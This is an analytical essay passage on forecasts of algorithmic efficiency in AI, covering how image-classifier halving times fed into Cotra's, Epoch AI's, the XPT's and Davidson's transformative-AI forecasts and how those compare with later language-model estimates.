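There seems to be no comparable record for image generators, so none of these figures can be compared with a matching one for image generation. The Rosetta Stone data include a few benchmarks with images or video, but those test how well a language model understands images, not how well it generates them. A matched study would need a measure of image quality that stayed comparable for several years, and the training compute or price of every model that set a record on it.

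FID can't provide this for commercial systems. Its standard version uses ImageNet classes instead of written prompts, and the best research models already score better than real photographs. Public rankings in which people choose between two pictures come closer, because an old model can stay in the ranking as a fixed reference. But companies seldom publish the training compute of their image generators, so these rankings could at best support a study of prices.

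Prices of image models would raise the same problem as prices of language models, but more severely. Step distillation might cut the price of a picture by a factor of ten or more while adding to the compute needed for training, and that price drop would not reflect how efficiently the original model learned. The closest substitute for measuring training efficiency is still the set of ImageNet comparisons, which imply halving times of 2 to 16 months. They involve much smaller models, and they include neither the reinforcement learning nor the changes in data that account for so much of the measured progress in language models.

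## Forecasts that applied an image-model rate to other AI

In 2020 the main rate available to forecasters came from Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a given accuracy halved every 16 months. Several people used this rate to predict progress in AI generally. Later estimates for language models allow at least a rough check of those forecasts.

The simplest approach was to use the image-model rate unchanged. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* calculates that if the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 16 months across machine learning, efficiency would rise about 160-fold by the end of the decade. Language models would gain that much in less than five years if their efficiency tripled every year, which is a common estimate. Two better-known forecasts also started from image classifiers, but assumed slower progress towards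 more general AI.

### Cotra's slower rate

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra tried to predict when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated how much compute this would take with 2020 methods, using six guesses based on such things as the computation a human brain does in a lifetime or all animal brains did over evolution. She then forecast how quickly chips would get cheaper, budgets would grow and better algorithms would reduce the compute required.

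*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) quotes Cotra's reasoning about algorithms, the part of her forecast she had thought about least. She relied mainly on the ImageNet study. She also cited commercial solvers for mixed-integer problems, whose solving time had halved every 13 months over 21 years, and a colleague's reading of Grace's six domains, which gave halving times of 13 to 36 months.

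Cotra had two reasons to expect slower progress towards transformative AI. Researchers can test an idea for image classifiers directly on ImageNet, but they can't measure how much an idea reduces the compute needed for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Progress would have to come indirectly, such as from methods developed for classifiers or language models that turn out to help. A transformative model might also require progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control.

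Separate problems would slow the fall in a system's total training compute. Suppose a system has two parts that each take 10^25 FLOP to train, and that the compute needed halves every year for one part and every three years for the other. After three years, the parts need 1.25 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The total has fallen 3.2-fold, an average halving time of 21 months. Once the first part's share is negligible, the total halves only every 36 months.

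Cotra chose halving times of 2 to 3.5 years and capped the total gain by 2100 at between 100-fold and 100,000-fold. The halving time and the cap both depended on the guess about required compute. The lowest guess had the longest halving time and a cap of 100-fold, because there is less compute to save when a model already takes little to train. She didn't explain how she got from 16 months to two years or more. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, estimates that she multiplied the halving times in her sources by about 1.7.

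### Epoch AI's domain transfer multiplier

In 2023 Epoch AI published a forecasting model that multiplies a yearly rate of progress in computer vision by an explicit "domain transfer multiplier", which represents how much faster or slower progress towards transformative models might be. The multiplier comes from an internal poll rather than measurements.

The model expresses rates in orders of magnitude a year, so a rate of 1 would be a tenfold gain every year. According to the appendix, each simulation draws two numbers:

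- a vision rate, from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.156
- a multiplier, from a lognormal distribution whose logarithm has a mean of −0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.488

The median multiplier is e^(−0.41), or about 0.66. Multiplying it by the mean vision rate of 0.55 orders of magnitude a year gives 0.365, a gain of about 2.3 times a year. Without the multiplier, the gain would be about 3.5 times a year. From 2022 to 2030, these rates give total gains of about 830-fold and 25,000-fold, so the poll result lowers the projected gain by a factor of about 30.

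The poll's 80% interval for the multiplier runs from 0.36 to 1.24, with about a one in five chance of a value above 1, which would mean faster progress than in vision. Cotra's adjustment was similar in size. She lengthened the halving time from 16 months to two years, which multiplies the rate by 0.67. Her longer halving times imply multipliers as low as 0.38.

The model's main text gives a different vision rate, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which matches the 9-month halving time from Erdil and Besiroglu's statistical fit. With the median multiplier, this is only 1.8 times a year, or about 130-fold by 2030. The appendix's figure seems to be out of date, because its 80% range, 0.35 to 0.75, is the same as the range from an earlier staff poll that Epoch AI says it replaced with the vision estimate in July 2023.

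The model also limits the total gain:

limited gain = L·(1 − e^(−G/L))

G is the gain that the yearly rate would give without a limit, and L is the largest gain possible. When G is a tenth of L, the formula reduces it by only 5%. When G equals L, the limited gain is 63% of L, and it levels off as G grows further. The median L is about 160,000. At 0.365 orders of magnitude a year, G would take 14 years to reach that, so in a typical simulation the limit hardly matters before the mid-2030s. But L's 80% interval runs from about 180 to a trillion, and with a limit of 180, progress would have nearly stopped by 2030.

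### Forecasts of the image rate itself

Forecasters also disagreed about how fast image classifiers would improve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). One question asked how much more efficient ImageNet training would be than AlexNet's by the end of 2024 and by the end of 2030. About 30 of the tournament's 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, answered it. Hadshar calculates that their median forecasts imply the compute needed would halve every 1.6 years, or 19 months.

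They therefore expected slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had measured, even for the same kind of model. Some argued that researchers cared more about accuracy than efficiency, or that a good classifier might need some minimum amount of compute. Others replied that several recent models already seemed much more efficient than the record holder.

The superforecasters' rate was faster than Cotra's, but the two aren't directly comparable because hers was for transformative AI. Multiplying the superforecasters' 1.6 years by Hadshar's estimate of Cotra's adjustment gives 2.7 years, in the middle of Cotra's range. When the other inputs to Cotra's model also came from the superforecasters, switching between 1.6 and 2.7 years made little difference to the predicted date of transformative AI. Their expectations of slower growth in spending and a slower fall in chip prices mattered much more.

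### How far off the forecasts were

Alexander, drawing on a 2025 review by John Crox, says Cotra assumed a gain of about 1.3 times a year, compared with a later estimate of 3.0 times. The table shows the total gain over five years under several assumed rates.

| Assumption | Yearly gain | Halving time | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rate, according to Alexander | 1.3× | 32 months | 4× |
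| XPT forecast for ImageNet, unadjusted | 1.5× | 19 months | 9× |
| Hernandez and Brown's rate, unadjusted | 1.7× | 16 months | 13× |
| Epoch AI's main-text rate with median multiplier | 1.8× | 14 months | 21× |
| Epoch AI's appendix rate with median multiplier | 2.3× | 10 months | 67× |
| Epoch AI's main-text rate, unadjusted | 2.5× | 9 months | 100× |
| Later estimate for language models | 3× | 7½ months | 243× |

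Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, scored a later model by Tom Davidson, not Cotra's. In Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, better software also multiplies the value of physical compute, but its growth depends on how much effort goes into research. Davidson assumed that research inputs would grow by about 18% a year, plus population growth, and that each doubling of inputs would produce 1.25 doublings of efficiency. The 18% growth alone would multiply efficiency by 1.18^1.25, or about 1.23, each year. To match the estimate of a threefold yearly gain, Crox raised the growth of inputs to 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. He did not measure research inputs. Cotra's forecast is therefore a better test of whether the image-model rate carries over to other AI.

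The two accounts also differ on effective compute. Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. For Davidson's model, Crox gives corresponding figures of 2.5-fold and about 12-fold.

Alexander argues that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. Simple arithmetic supports this. If transformative AI requires 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute, getting there takes about 22 years at Cotra's growth rate of 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Raising only the algorithms' contribution, from 1.3-fold to 3-fold a year, increases Cotra's rate to 8.3-fold and shortens the time to 13 years. Using the unadjusted ImageNet rate of 1.7-fold instead would have given 4.7-fold a year, or 18 years.

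But this calculation leaves out Cotra's limits on the total gain. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would reach a 100-fold limit in just over four years and a 1,000-fold limit in just over six. Correcting her rate but keeping the limits would have moved the forecast by much less than nine years.

Crox's results also suggest that the correction had a smaller effect. Newer figures for both compute and algorithms moved Davidson's date for full economic automation from 2040 to late 2034. To reach about 2030, Crox also cut the compute required from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, judging that AI systems in 2024 could automate 1 to 10% of AI research tasks. Crox calls this change the more debatable of the two. Alexander's summary attributes the 2030 date to the newer figures alone.

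### An easy target

Alexander blames the ImageNet study's easy target, AlexNet-level performance. By this account, researchers had already found most of the simple ways to reach that level with less compute, while the most capable AI still had plenty of room to improve.

The evidence from image classifiers only partly supports the idea that progress looks slower when measured at an easy target. In Erdil and Besiroglu's fit, the compute needed for 88% accuracy fell much faster than the compute needed for 60%. But even at 60%, slightly below the AlexNet level of about 63% that Hernandez and Brown used, the fit gives a halving time of 7.7 months, less than half of their 16 months. An easy target can't explain that difference. Hernandez and Brown also found nearly the same halving time when they used ResNet-50's higher accuracy as the target.

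### A discount in the wrong direction

Cotra's adjustment of the ImageNet rate, from 1.7 to 1.3 times a year, made the miss larger, but it accounts for only about 30% of the gap to 3 on a log scale. The rest would have remained if she had used the ImageNet rate unchanged.

Much of that remainder comes from uncertainty about image classifiers themselves. If Cotra had had the 9-month halving time that Erdil and Besiroglu published two years later, an unadjusted forecast would have been a 2.5-fold gain per year, close to the estimate for language models. Epoch AI's multiplier has the same problem. To give a threefold yearly gain, it would have to be 1.2 with the main text's vision rate but 0.87 with the appendix's, so whether a discount was justified depends on which vision rate it applies to.

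The threefold estimate doesn't directly test Cotra's reasons for the discount, either. It is based on how well language models predict text, which researchers can measure and improve directly, as they can ImageNet accuracy. Progress towards transformative AI might still be slower. Her argument about separate problems has so far looked less important than it did in 2020, since one language model can now write code, solve mathematical problems and interpret images. Training such a model more efficiently can help with all of these at once. Motor control remains more separate, but AI may be able to transform research or office work without it.

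### Gains from scale and data

The ImageNet study used fixed photographs and an easy target, so it also left out the gains that language developers got from better data and larger budgets. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments at MIT suggest that a hypothetical developer would appear to become 63% more efficient every year, relative to an LSTM, simply by training larger Transformers. If scale contributed that much to the threefold yearly gain, everything else would contribute a factor of about 1.8 a year, close to the unadjusted ImageNet rate. This comparison is rough because the 63% depends on the baseline and on how fast budgets grow.

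The NanoGPT contest, which also fixes the target and the data, gives a similar result. Its gain was about 1.6 times a year, close to what the ImageNet rate would have predicted and higher than Cotra's 1.3. Her starting figure may therefore have been reasonable for algorithms at a fixed scale, but too low for all the changes that reduce the compute needed to train a capable model.

If gains from algorithms do grow with scale, forecasters can't predict budgets and algorithmic gains separately. A forecaster who underestimates how fast budgets will grow will also underestimate the measured gain from algorithms. Cotra's, Davidson's and Epoch AI's models all multiply the two together, and none includes this effect.

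### Is threefold a year the right benchmark?

Crox warns that the threefold figure, which comes from Ho and colleagues' perplexity study, is hard to measure well. The study's published interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months. That excludes 32 months, which is Cotra's rate by Alexander's scoring, but includes the ImageNet rate of 16 months, so the study doesn't show that language models improved faster than that. If Whitfill's rough argument about selection bias is right, the halving time could be about seven years, in which case Cotra would have been too optimistic.

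Other evidence suggests that threefold is too low. Epoch AI's more recent review puts the yearly fall in training compute at several-fold, possibly tenfold or more. The Rosetta Stone study found a sixfold fall, and MIRI's best guess for catch-up progress was 20-fold. These estimates include improvements made after pretraining, so they are closer to what Cotra was forecasting, which was the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by any method. However, catch-up rates are weaker evidence about abilities that no model has reached yet. By these estimates, her error was larger than Alexander's scoring suggests.

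With this much uncertainty, using a single number for algorithmic progress was likely to make a forecast look too precise. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objected, before the scoring was possible, that her inputs for algorithms, chip prices and spending were point estimates. Epoch AI's 2023 model used distributions instead. By a rough calculation from the appendix, its 80% interval for progress before the limit was 1.5 to 5.4 times a year, which includes threefold but falls just short of the Rosetta Stone study's sixfold.
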